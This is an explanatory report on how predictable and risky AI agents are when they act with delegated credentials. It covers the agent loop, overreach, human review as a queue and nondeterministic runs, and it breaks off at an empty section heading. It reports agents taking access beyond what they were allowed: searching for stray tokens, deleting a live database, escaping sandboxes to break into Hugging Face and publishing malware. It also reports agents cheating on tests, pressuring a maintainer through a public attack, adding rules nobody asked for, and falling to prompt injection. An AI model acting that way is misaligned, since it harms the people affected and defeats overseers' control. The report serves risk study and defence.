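# Predictability and risk assessment of AI agents acting with delegated permissions

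## What an agent with delegated permissions is

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing the next one. An agent has delegated permissions when a person or organisation, called its principal, has given it the power to act on their systems. The principal usually does this through a credential, which is a token, key or account that makes a system accept the agent's calls. With the right credentials, an agent can answer a principal's email, change files, buy goods or delete records.

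Software has held powerful credentials for decades. A backup script, for example, can delete old files, but a programmer wrote every step of it, and a colleague could read the steps before anyone ran it. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, describes agents as shifting control from code that engineers can verify beforehand to decisions that a model makes from natural language as it runs. An agent's risk is hard to assess because nobody can list its steps in advance and it takes them faster than a person can check.

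In this invented example, an online shop runs an agent that finds and removes unused database copies, which its engineers often make for testing and then forget. The numbers are also invented, to keep the arithmetic simple. Each task takes 80 seconds and 40 tool calls (each an action on an outside system), one every 2 seconds. Of those calls, 36 only read something and 4 change something. At 500 tasks a month, the agent makes 20,000 calls, 2,000 of them changes. Its credential can delete any database in the shop's account, including the live one that holds customers' orders.

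### The agent loop

A task begins with an instruction, such as "remove the database copies that nobody uses". The program that runs the agent puts the instruction in the model's context (all the text the model reads before it produces output), along with a description of each tool the model can use.

The model then writes its output, which may include reasoning in plain words, but only a tool call leads to an action. The call gives the name of a tool and the values to use with it, in a format that the program recognises. Because a language model can only write text, the program sends the call to the database service, together with the credential. The service checks the credential, carries out or refuses the call, and returns a result, such as a list of thirty databases with the date someone last opened each. The program adds this result to the context, the model reads the updated context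 and writes its next output, and the cycle repeats until an output contains no tool call. The whole sequence of actions and results is the agent's trajectory. Calls that alter something outside the agent are state-changing calls, and the clean-up agent makes four of them in each trajectory.

Shi and colleagues write the same cycle in symbols. At step *t* the agent has a belief *B*, from which it forms an intention *I*; if the system permits it, the intention becomes an action *A*, which yields an observation *O*, and the observation feeds the next belief:

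*B*ₜ → *I*ₜ → *A*ₜ → *O*ₜ → *B*ₜ₊₁

"Belief" here is a technical term for the agent's working picture of the world. An error at one point in this circle can affect the steps that follow. Suppose the date of last use counts only human log-ins. A copy that is read by a nightly sales report would then look abandoned, and every later step would build on that misreading. Any text that arrives as a result can also change the agent's next action, whoever wrote it.

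A safeguard can sit between the model's output and the outside system. It may be an approval prompt, which asks a person to say yes or no, or an action classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each call. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the company's Claude-based coding agent would by default replace a person's approval with an automated check.

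### How authority reaches an agent

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish delegation from splitting a task into parts. Whoever delegates also transfers authority and responsibility, and someone must be accountable for the outcome. Authority can be transferred in several ways, which differ in how much power they give and in what the records contain afterwards.

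An agent may work inside the user's own session, for instance in a browser where the user has already logged in. It then has the same access as the user, and the receiving system may be unable to distinguish the agent's calls from the user's. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks a company assistant for permission to view a dashboard. Her sign-in establishes who she is and her request establishes what she wants, but neither determines what the assistant may do for her.

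An access token with a stated scope lists what its holder may do, and the receiving system refuses anything else. Vuppala points to two existing standards for such tokens. OAuth Token Exchange lets an agent act on a user's behalf under its own identity, so the application receives both identities. Rich Authorization Requests let a token specify one action on one resource, such as viewing a single dashboard. But a scope can only use permissions that the receiving system defines. A database service may well offer a permission to delete databases, but probably not one to delete only the copies that nobody needs.

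Many organisations take the quicker option of giving the agent a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and letting many users send requests through it. The account needs enough permissions for the most demanding of those requests, so every request runs with those permissions. The log then shows only the account, and Biometric Update warns that no one can later tell from the record who wanted a change and who approved it. The clean-up agent gets its authority from a shared service account of this kind.

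Authority can also come from another agent. In a common design, an orchestrator agent divides a task among sub-agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instruction in place of a user's message, so the task looks fully authorised even if the orchestrator made it up. Tomašev and colleagues expect the problem to grow as delegation chains lengthen, because each agent complies with anything that does not violate a hard rule, and a small misreading of the principal's intent passes from agent to agent unquestioned.

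### What the credential allows, what the principal wanted, what the agent does

Three sets of actions are easy to confuse: those the credential allows (*A*), those the principal wants or would approve (*W*), and those the agent takes in a given run (*D*). For the clean-up agent, *A* includes deleting every database in the account. *W* covers deleting copies that nobody needs, and nobody at the shop has written *W* down in full. *D* can differ from one run to the next.

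An ordinary permission check compares *D* with *A* and does not take *W* into account. Overreach is an action that the credential allows but the principal did not ask for or would not have approved, so it is inside *A* but outside *W*. The rule of least privilege, which gives an agent only the permissions its task needs, is meant to shrink *A* towards *W*. It cannot close the gap entirely, because the same permission can often be used for both good and bad ends. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an agent permitted to read email can summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links.

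In the opposite mismatch, the principal wants something that the credential does not allow, so the agent meets a refusal partway through its task and may look for a way around it. Anthropic describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. If it had found and used one, it would have enlarged *A* on its own, and an assessment based on the credential its principal gave it would have been out of date.

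Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a version of this problem that long predates language models. A compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had permission to write in its own directory, which also held the billing file. A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, which overwrote the file. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's request, and had no way to state which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program with real authority that someone leads into using that authority for the wrong party. Agents are more exposed than Hardy's compiler because a user had to run the compiler to misdirect it, whereas an agent reads its principal's instructions and a stranger's web page as text in the same context.

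### Four causes of a dangerous action

Overreach refers to an agent's action, whatever its cause. Anthropic distinguishes four causes in its early 2026 account of auto mode.

The company calls one of them overeager behaviour, which is overreach in the everyday sense. The agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only those on the local machine. This behaviour can occur without an attacker. Vuppala's own test assistant was supposed to file access requests, but it tried to grant a user access directly after a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day.

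An agent makes an honest mistake when it has the facts wrong. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a web form. It submitted the form several times, expecting one more confirmation page.

In a prompt injection, someone redirects the agent to another purpose by planting text in material it reads. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's stored passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent sends them.

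The remaining cause is a model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote of this in early 2026, "We don't currently see this in practice".

Anthropic has since changed its account of misalignment more than its account of goals. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic first treated the cases as closer to operational failures. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems behind them and conceded that its models "are not perfectly aligned". In a fuller assessment on 9 September, which added a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew the July reading because it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now called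 the behaviour misaligned on two counts: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to pursue the task even when this could do harm. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public Python software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Yet Anthropic found no evidence "of goals beyond the assigned task".

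The early 2026 statement therefore holds only in a narrow sense. Anthropic does not report a model following a goal of its own in ordinary use, but it no longer equates misalignment with having such a goal. The incidents do not fit neatly into the four causes. Overeager behaviour is the closest, although "trying to help" seems too favourable a description of a model that attacks strangers' machines while discounting the signs that they are real. The finding about goals also rests so far on Anthropic's own investigation. The company has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent one.

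Later evidence is mixed on whether agents that misbehave are pursuing their assigned task or an aim of their own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards switched off, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, AISI found that the model continued even after learning that its target was a real person with no part in the test. It was still trying to get the data it had been instructed to retrieve. A separate research post by Anthropic (2026) reports simulations, across models from several developers, designed to find misaligned conduct by agents. The post also cites as a warning sign a case from outside the laboratory,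 in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on the maintainer of a volunteer project that had rejected its code, to make him reverse the decision. This agent seems more likely to have had an aim of its own, but an agent trying only to finish its task might have done the same.

Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic also rejected viral claims that Claude secretly sabotages users' work. The most prominent claim came from the head of a matchmaking firm, who had told a model from one of Anthropic's rivals to check for sabotage. The timeline he published fits overreach at least as well as sabotage. One helper agent labelled ethnicity a protected trait, another extended the rule to skin tone, and a later agent adopted the rule on a new task, although the firm's engineers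 had asked to keep preferences about those traits.

### What risk means

To compare such events, an assessor needs a definition of risk that covers more than the worst case. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define it through three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

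*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

In one scenario for the shop, the agent deletes a copy an engineer still wanted, which wastes an afternoon. In a second, it deletes the copy used for the nightly sales report, and in a third, it deletes the live orders. Kaplan and Garrick would call the credential that makes all three possible a hazard, meaning a source of danger. Risk also includes the likelihood that the hazard leads to a loss.

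Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "probability times consequence". A 1-in-10 chance of losing £1,000 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing £1 million both come to £100, but a small shop can absorb the smaller loss and may not survive the larger one. They prefer a curve that shows the probability of losing at least any given amount. To draw it, the assessor orders the scenarios from least to most damaging and adds each one's probability to those of all the worse ones: *Pᵢ* = *pᵢ* + *pᵢ₊₁* + … + *p*_N.

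A critic of reactor safety studies complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick agree and add a category, *s*_N₊₁, for everything the analysts have not thought of. Analysts assign it a probability like any other scenario, using as evidence the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This category probably deserves more weight for agents than for pipes and valves, since an agent assembles its own sequence of steps each time.

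They distinguish a probability, which expresses a state of knowledge, from a frequency, which is the outcome of repeated trials. People need probabilities most where data are scarce. At 500 tasks a month, the shop will soon have a usable frequency for small slips. But the agent may run for years without ever deleting the live orders, and the shop would still have to put a probability on that event.

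## Why human review falls behind

The shop would worry less about that probability if an engineer read each of the agent's calls and stopped the bad ones. But reading them takes time, and attention tends to fade when nearly every call is harmless.

### Review as a queue

Calls that need a decision form a queue in front of the reviewer. Its behaviour depends on *λ*, the number of calls that arrive per second, and *s*, the number of seconds the reviewer needs for each. Their product is the load:

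*ρ* = *λ* × *s*

The load is the time needed to review the calls, divided by the time the reviewer has. At 0.5, the reviewer is busy half the time. Above 1, calls arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, and the backlog grows for as long as the agent keeps running.

Suppose an engineer at the shop needs 15 seconds to read a call, see which database it names and decide whether to allow it. The clean-up agent makes 40 calls in 80 seconds, and reviewing them takes 600 seconds, so the load is 600/80, or 7.5. When the agent finishes its task, the engineer has decided on five calls and is reading the sixth.

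The engineer could skip the 36 calls that only read something, but would then miss any that read what they shouldn't. The 4 state-changing calls need 60 seconds of review in an 80-second task, a load of 0.75, which one person can manage. If the shop starts a second agent, the load doubles to 1.5. Six state-changing calls then arrive every minute, and the engineer can review only four. After an hour, 120 calls are waiting, and the newest will wait half an hour for review.

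A load below 1 doesn't guarantee a quick decision, because calls come in bunches. The clean-up agent would probably spend most of a task looking through databases and then request its four deletions 2 seconds apart. If each review takes 15 seconds, the engineer would decide on the last deletion 54 seconds after the agent requested it. If calls arrive at random and every review takes the same time *s*, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins as *ρs* / (2(1 − *ρ*)), where *ρ* is the load. For 15-second reviews, the average wait is 22.5 seconds at a load of 0.75 and 142.5 seconds at 0.95. An organization that wants prompt decisions therefore has to leave its reviewer idle for a good part of the time.

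A review may also take longer than fifteen seconds, since the engineer might have to ask a colleague whether anyone still needs a copy. If each review takes a minute, the four state-changing calls of a single agent already produce a load of 3.

### Waiting, sampling and approving unread

One remedy is to make the agent wait for each decision. If it pauses at all 40 calls, a task takes 680 seconds instead of 80. If it pauses only at the 4 changes, a task takes 140 seconds. A waiting agent makes no new calls, so the backlog can't grow without limit. But even when the agent pauses only at changes, each task needs a minute of review, so one engineer can clear at most 60 tasks an hour, and none while away, however many agents the shop runs. That is enough for this shop, whose 500 tasks a month need about eight hours of review in total, but not for a company that wants dozens of agents working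 through the night.

The engineer could instead read a random sample. Reading one call in ten reduces the load for the 40 calls from 7.5 to 0.75. Sampling is a reasonable way to learn how often the agent makes mistakes, but it gives poor protection against a single disaster. If one of the month's 2,000 changes deletes the live orders, a one-in-ten sample will miss it nine times out of ten. Even if the sample includes that change, the engineer will read it after the deletion unless the agent waits for sampled calls to be reviewed.

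The engineer can also approve calls without reading them, and a busy engineer can start doing this without deciding to. A click takes perhaps 2 seconds, so the four changes in a task produce a load of only 0.1. This removes the queue, but nobody is checking the calls. The log will still show that a named engineer approved every deletion, which may mislead a later investigator into blaming someone who had no realistic chance of reading the calls.

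### How many dangerous commands people stop

Anthropic tested how far this drift goes in a study published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in an environment set up for the study, and approved or refused its commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything harmful, and the vendor recorded each tester's decision.

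Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An engineer who approved every call of the clean-up agent would reach 50 prompts during the second task, while one who saw only the state-changing calls would reach 50 during the thirteenth.

Anthropic's action classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved. Of the 116 commands it allowed, the testers stopped 6, about 5%. As a rough estimate, adding a person as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder than average for people to catch as well.

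Data from ordinary use are consistent with these results but are weaker evidence on their own. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in its earlier account of auto mode. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all were harmless, and Anthropic acknowledges that most probably concern safe, routine commands. Users' responses to plans are more informative. When Claude presents a plan for approval before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, thirteen times the rate for single commands, so they apparently do push back when they are shown something they can judge.

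The tester study has limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making that product the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so a bad approval would not have harmed them, and a developer responsible for years of customer records might read more closely. Knowing about the evaluation could have made the testers more careful, or less careful if it convinced them that nothing in the environment was real.

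Anthropic examined sessions from people's real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It looked for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, and found it in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But a model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The exact figure of 13.6% probably doesn't carry over to other settings. The decline over a session is easier to believe, since it compares testers under the same artificial conditions.

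### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Some users stop approving individual actions altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions to study how much people leave to agents. The company measured the length of Claude Code's turns, each of which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, however, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling back somewhat. At the clean-up agent's pace, an agent would make 1,350 calls in 45 minutes.

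The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

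Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. The company argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber goes further, calling approval of each action a formality that users "power through" and urging companies to build firm limits into their systems instead.

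The interruption figures are less reassuring than Anthropic suggests, because they don't measure whether users stepped in before the agent did any damage. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These are good reasons to interrupt, but they rarely suggest that a user caught a dangerous command just before it ran.

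Human supervision also seems to decrease as tasks get harder. On Anthropic's public API, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks and 67% in the most complex. Claude classified these calls, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the real shares may be lower. Claude Code partly makes up for the decrease by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments, and an agent that is confidently wrong about a database, for example, has no reason to ask.

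### A database deleted in nine seconds

Interrupting an agent works only if the harm takes longer than a person's reaction. At PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses, the harm happened too quickly. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the event to 24 April 2026. Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, where developers try out changes away from the live system. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of events from Railway, which hosted the database. According to that account, the agent decided that a deletion would help to fix an unrelated problem, found an access token stored on the user's machine, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database.

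Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports founder Jeremy Crane's account that a single call deleted both the PocketOS database and its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that disrupted the company and its customers. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick for a person but was too late to stop the call. Because the deletion took nine seconds, an engineer who needed 15 seconds to review the call would not have finished before the data was gone.

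Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. His post doesn't name the customer, but Tom's Hardware identifies it as PocketOS. Abdelwahab also explains that a volume deleted on Railway's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while a deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once and offered no undo. Even a careful reviewer who knew only the website might have approved the deletion, expecting to have two days to reverse it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface.

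A person at the keyboard can be too late as well. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online learning community with more than 100,000 members. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 he was using Claude Code to set up a new website when he realised that the agent had begun destroying the live system of an existing one. Because of a small configuration mistake on a new laptop, the automation had failed to distinguish real resources from duplicates. The AI Incident Database records that the deletion put two and a half years of data at risk, and that Amazon, which hosted the site, later restored a snapshot.

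In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says that he teaches Terraform, the tool that carried out the deletion, and that he knew the project so well that applying changes to it felt natural. That familiarity may have made him less likely to stop and read the changes first.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, so people had days to react. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages through a service that supplied them with software, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on their tests.

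*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files on their improvised message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand. At 15 seconds per item, one person would need about 290 hours to read all 70,000, more than twice as long as the agents took to produce them. That doesn't include time to review the actions the agents took between posts.

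The timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from its shorter public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a test and advise that the run need not stop |
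| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity on its own systems |
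| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were the likely source and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its part |

OpenAI made its finding nine days after the break-in began. On 17 July, four days after the attack ended, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. By then, OpenAI's agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, on OpenAI's own systems.

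The queue explains why nobody read the messages as they appeared, but it explains only part of the delay. OpenAI staff looked at parts of this activity in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The on-call staff in June saw that agents were using the software service as a message board but judged that the test could continue. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand what it meant. Faster review would not have solved either problem, because nobody had both all the information and the authority to stop the tests. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI is the only source for this account, because METR's investigation did not cover how the company detected and handled the incident.

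Reading everything afterwards was no easier. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded attack events to analyse. Its security team also used AI models, according to The Record, and complained that the models' safety filters hindered the analysis.

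The agents in these tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would behave like this. It is better evidence about oversight, because OpenAI had a monitoring system and security staff on call and now wants safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

### Where human review still works

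Human review can still keep up if only the few calls that need it reach a reviewer. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent making one call every 2 seconds would make an irreversible call about every four minutes. Reviewing these calls would take up 6% of a reviewer's time at 15 seconds each, or 24% at a minute each.

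Such a decision can usually wait, too. A forgotten database copy takes up little storage, so leaving its deletion in a queue overnight does negligible harm. When delay is dangerous, such as when an agent is shutting out an intruder, the shop would have to weigh the harm from waiting against the risk of a wrong decision.

Someone still has to identify the irreversible calls. Anthropic had Claude classify each call from its context, without access to the systems behind it. Whether an action can be undone may depend on those systems. In the PocketOS case, the same deletion was recoverable through one route and permanent through the other. The clean-up agent is also riskier than the average in Anthropic's sample, because one in ten of its calls changes something and its purpose is to delete.

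People may not read prompts carefully even when prompts are rare. The testers did better early in a session than late, which favours asking seldom. But even early on, about five in six approved the dangerous command, so asking seldom is not enough. The reviewer probably also needs to know the system, have something to lose, and see the facts that matter, such as who last used a database and whether anyone can restore it. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice fits its study only if those users read far more carefully than the testers did, and the study did not test people under those conditions.

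Reviewing plans is the most promising use of a person's attention. A plan describes in ordinary words what the agent intends to do before it acts, so a user can compare it with what they wanted. Reviewing a plan also takes less time than reviewing each action separately. If the clean-up agent put its four intended deletions in one list and an engineer spent 30 seconds reviewing it, the load would fall from 0.75 to 0.375.

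The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design or have thought of something to add. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its tester study, and a similar study with dangerous plans would help settle the question. Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. If an engineer approves a plan to delete four unused database copies, something other than the engineer must check that the agent's calls name those same four.

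## Why the sequence of actions cannot be predicted with certainty

An engineer who approves a plan still doesn't know which calls the agent will make to carry it out. If the shop gave the clean-up agent the same instruction twice, the agent might look through the databases in a different order or even delete different copies. This variation has sources both inside and outside the model.

### Sources of variation

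A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *zᵢ*, its probability is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads over the tokens. The software running the model then usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a simplified example in which a customer-support agent chooses between four actions, each treated as one token, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

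| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

An agent that faced this choice once in each of 500 tasks would deny about ten requests at temperature 1 and, on average, fewer than one at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the agent would look up the order every time. If the highest-scoring action is wrong, however, the agent makes the same mistake in every task.

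A pseudo-random number generator produces the draw, and the same starting value, or seed, always gives the same series of draws. Anyone who controlled the seed and held everything else fixed could therefore repeat a run exactly. Customers of commercial models often have less control. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, the temperature setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

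Even where customers can set the temperature to 0, the output can still vary, as Anthropic warned in a 2025 version of its documentation. One reason is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

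A model's scores come from very long sums, which the processor splits into parts and works on in parallel. The server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor splits the sums. Another customer's request can therefore slightly change the scores in the clean-up agent's request. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this change can reverse their order. According to the company, the scores vary mainly because the server's load "nondeterministically varies". The programmer Willison (2025) found this explanation convincing, although he, like many others, had believed the cause was that the parts finished in an unpredictable order.

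Caching is another numerical cause, along with batching. Servers save intermediate results from earlier text and reuse them, which changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied this effect by sending requests one at a time, so that batches could not vary. It also cites a measurement in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 percentage points when only the serving software changed.

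Outside systems also change between runs. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed cannot stop a web page or a database row from changing. An engineer might open an old copy and reset its date of last use, or a request might time out and lead the agent to try another route. Presenting the same facts in a different format can also affect an agent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore test whether agents still succeed when the order of data fields or the format of dates changes.

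Other people write some of what the agent reads. A colleague might name a database copy "keep until audit", and an attacker might plant an instruction. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) describes building an agent that looks for security flaws, a job that requires reading material that attackers control. Unlike a rounding error, an attacker's text is chosen for its effect. Attackers can also keep trying until something works, so a low failure rate in ordinary runs is poor evidence of how the agent will behave under attack.

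The instruction may be vague. "Remove the database copies that nobody uses" doesn't specify whether a copy that only a program reads counts as used, or how long a copy must sit idle before it counts as unused. The agent has to choose an interpretation, and it may choose a different one next time. An agent may respond differently to two wordings of the same request, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which Rabanser and colleagues also test.

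A provider can also change its service without telling customers. Midway through their project, Noumi and colleagues found that a component that wrote attack prompts for authorised tests was refusing work it had done the week before. Their code was the same, but the provider had changed its safety classifier. They advise customers to request a dated version of a model, rather than a name that always refers to the latest one, and to run a fixed set of test prompts before each job. A dated version might not have helped here, since the classifier had changed, not the model, but test prompts would probably have revealed the change.

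### How the loop amplifies a small difference

Each token the model writes becomes part of the context for the next one, so a single different token changes the probabilities of everything after it. In a chat, this often changes only the wording, but it can lead an agent to make a different tool call, whose output then affects the calls that follow.

Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two database queries, one for customers whose status is "active" and one for customers whose status is "active" or "pending". The queries differ by a few tokens but return different customers, and the agent's later decisions depend on those results.

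The same could happen at the shop. The clean-up agent might list copies that nobody has opened for 30 days in one run and for 90 days in another, both of which are reasonable limits. If the finance team opens a particular copy every two months, that copy can appear on the 30-day list but never on the 90-day list. The agent would then delete it in one run and keep it in the other because of the limit it chose near the start.

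Two runs can also take different sequences of actions and reach the same outcome. For example, the agent might check the same databases in another order and still delete the same four copies. But an engineer can't tell from the first difference between two runs whether it will affect the outcome.

### The chance that two runs match

Suppose a run involves *L* decisions. Let *Pᵢ* be the probability that two runs make the same choice at decision *i*, given that they have agreed on every decision before it. The probability that they agree all the way through is the product of these numbers. If none of them is larger than *k*, then

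*P*(match) = *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*_L ≤ *k*ᴸ

Noumi and colleagues use this bound to explain a complaint from two customers who scanned unchanged code twice and got different numbers of findings.

If *k* is 0.98 and each of the clean-up agent's 40 calls counts as one decision, the probability that two runs match is at most 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. With 200 decisions, it is under 2%. Yet the agent would seem consistent to anyone watching a single step. If it makes its usual choice 99% of the time and a single alternative otherwise, the probability that two runs agree on that step is 0.99² + 0.01², or about 0.98.

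| Highest chance of agreeing on a decision (*k*) | Limit for 40 decisions | Limit for 200 decisions | Limit for 1,350 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 45% | 1.8% | 1 in 700 billion |
| 0.99 | 67% | 13% | 1 in 780,000 |
| 0.999 | 96% | 82% | 26% |

The last column is for a 45-minute run at the clean-up agent's pace. A rehearsal gives almost no information about the exact sequence of actions in a run that long unless the agent is extremely consistent at every step.

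The bound's weakness is that *k* has to be the highest probability in the whole run. If the agent always starts by listing the databases, that decision has probability 1, so *k* is also 1 and the bound allows any probability. *L* should therefore include only decisions that could go more than one way.

The formula also shows that giving the model fewer decisions raises the limit. Noumi and colleagues recommend using fixed rules for steps that don't need a model, such as sorting files into types. If ordinary code did the clean-up agent's 36 reads and the model decided only on the 4 changes, the limit would rise from 45% to 92%. To reach 92% with all 40 decisions, the model's chance of diverging at each step would have to fall from 2% to 0.2%. The shop would lose some flexibility, since fixed code can't follow up on anything odd it reads.

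### Sixty thousand runs

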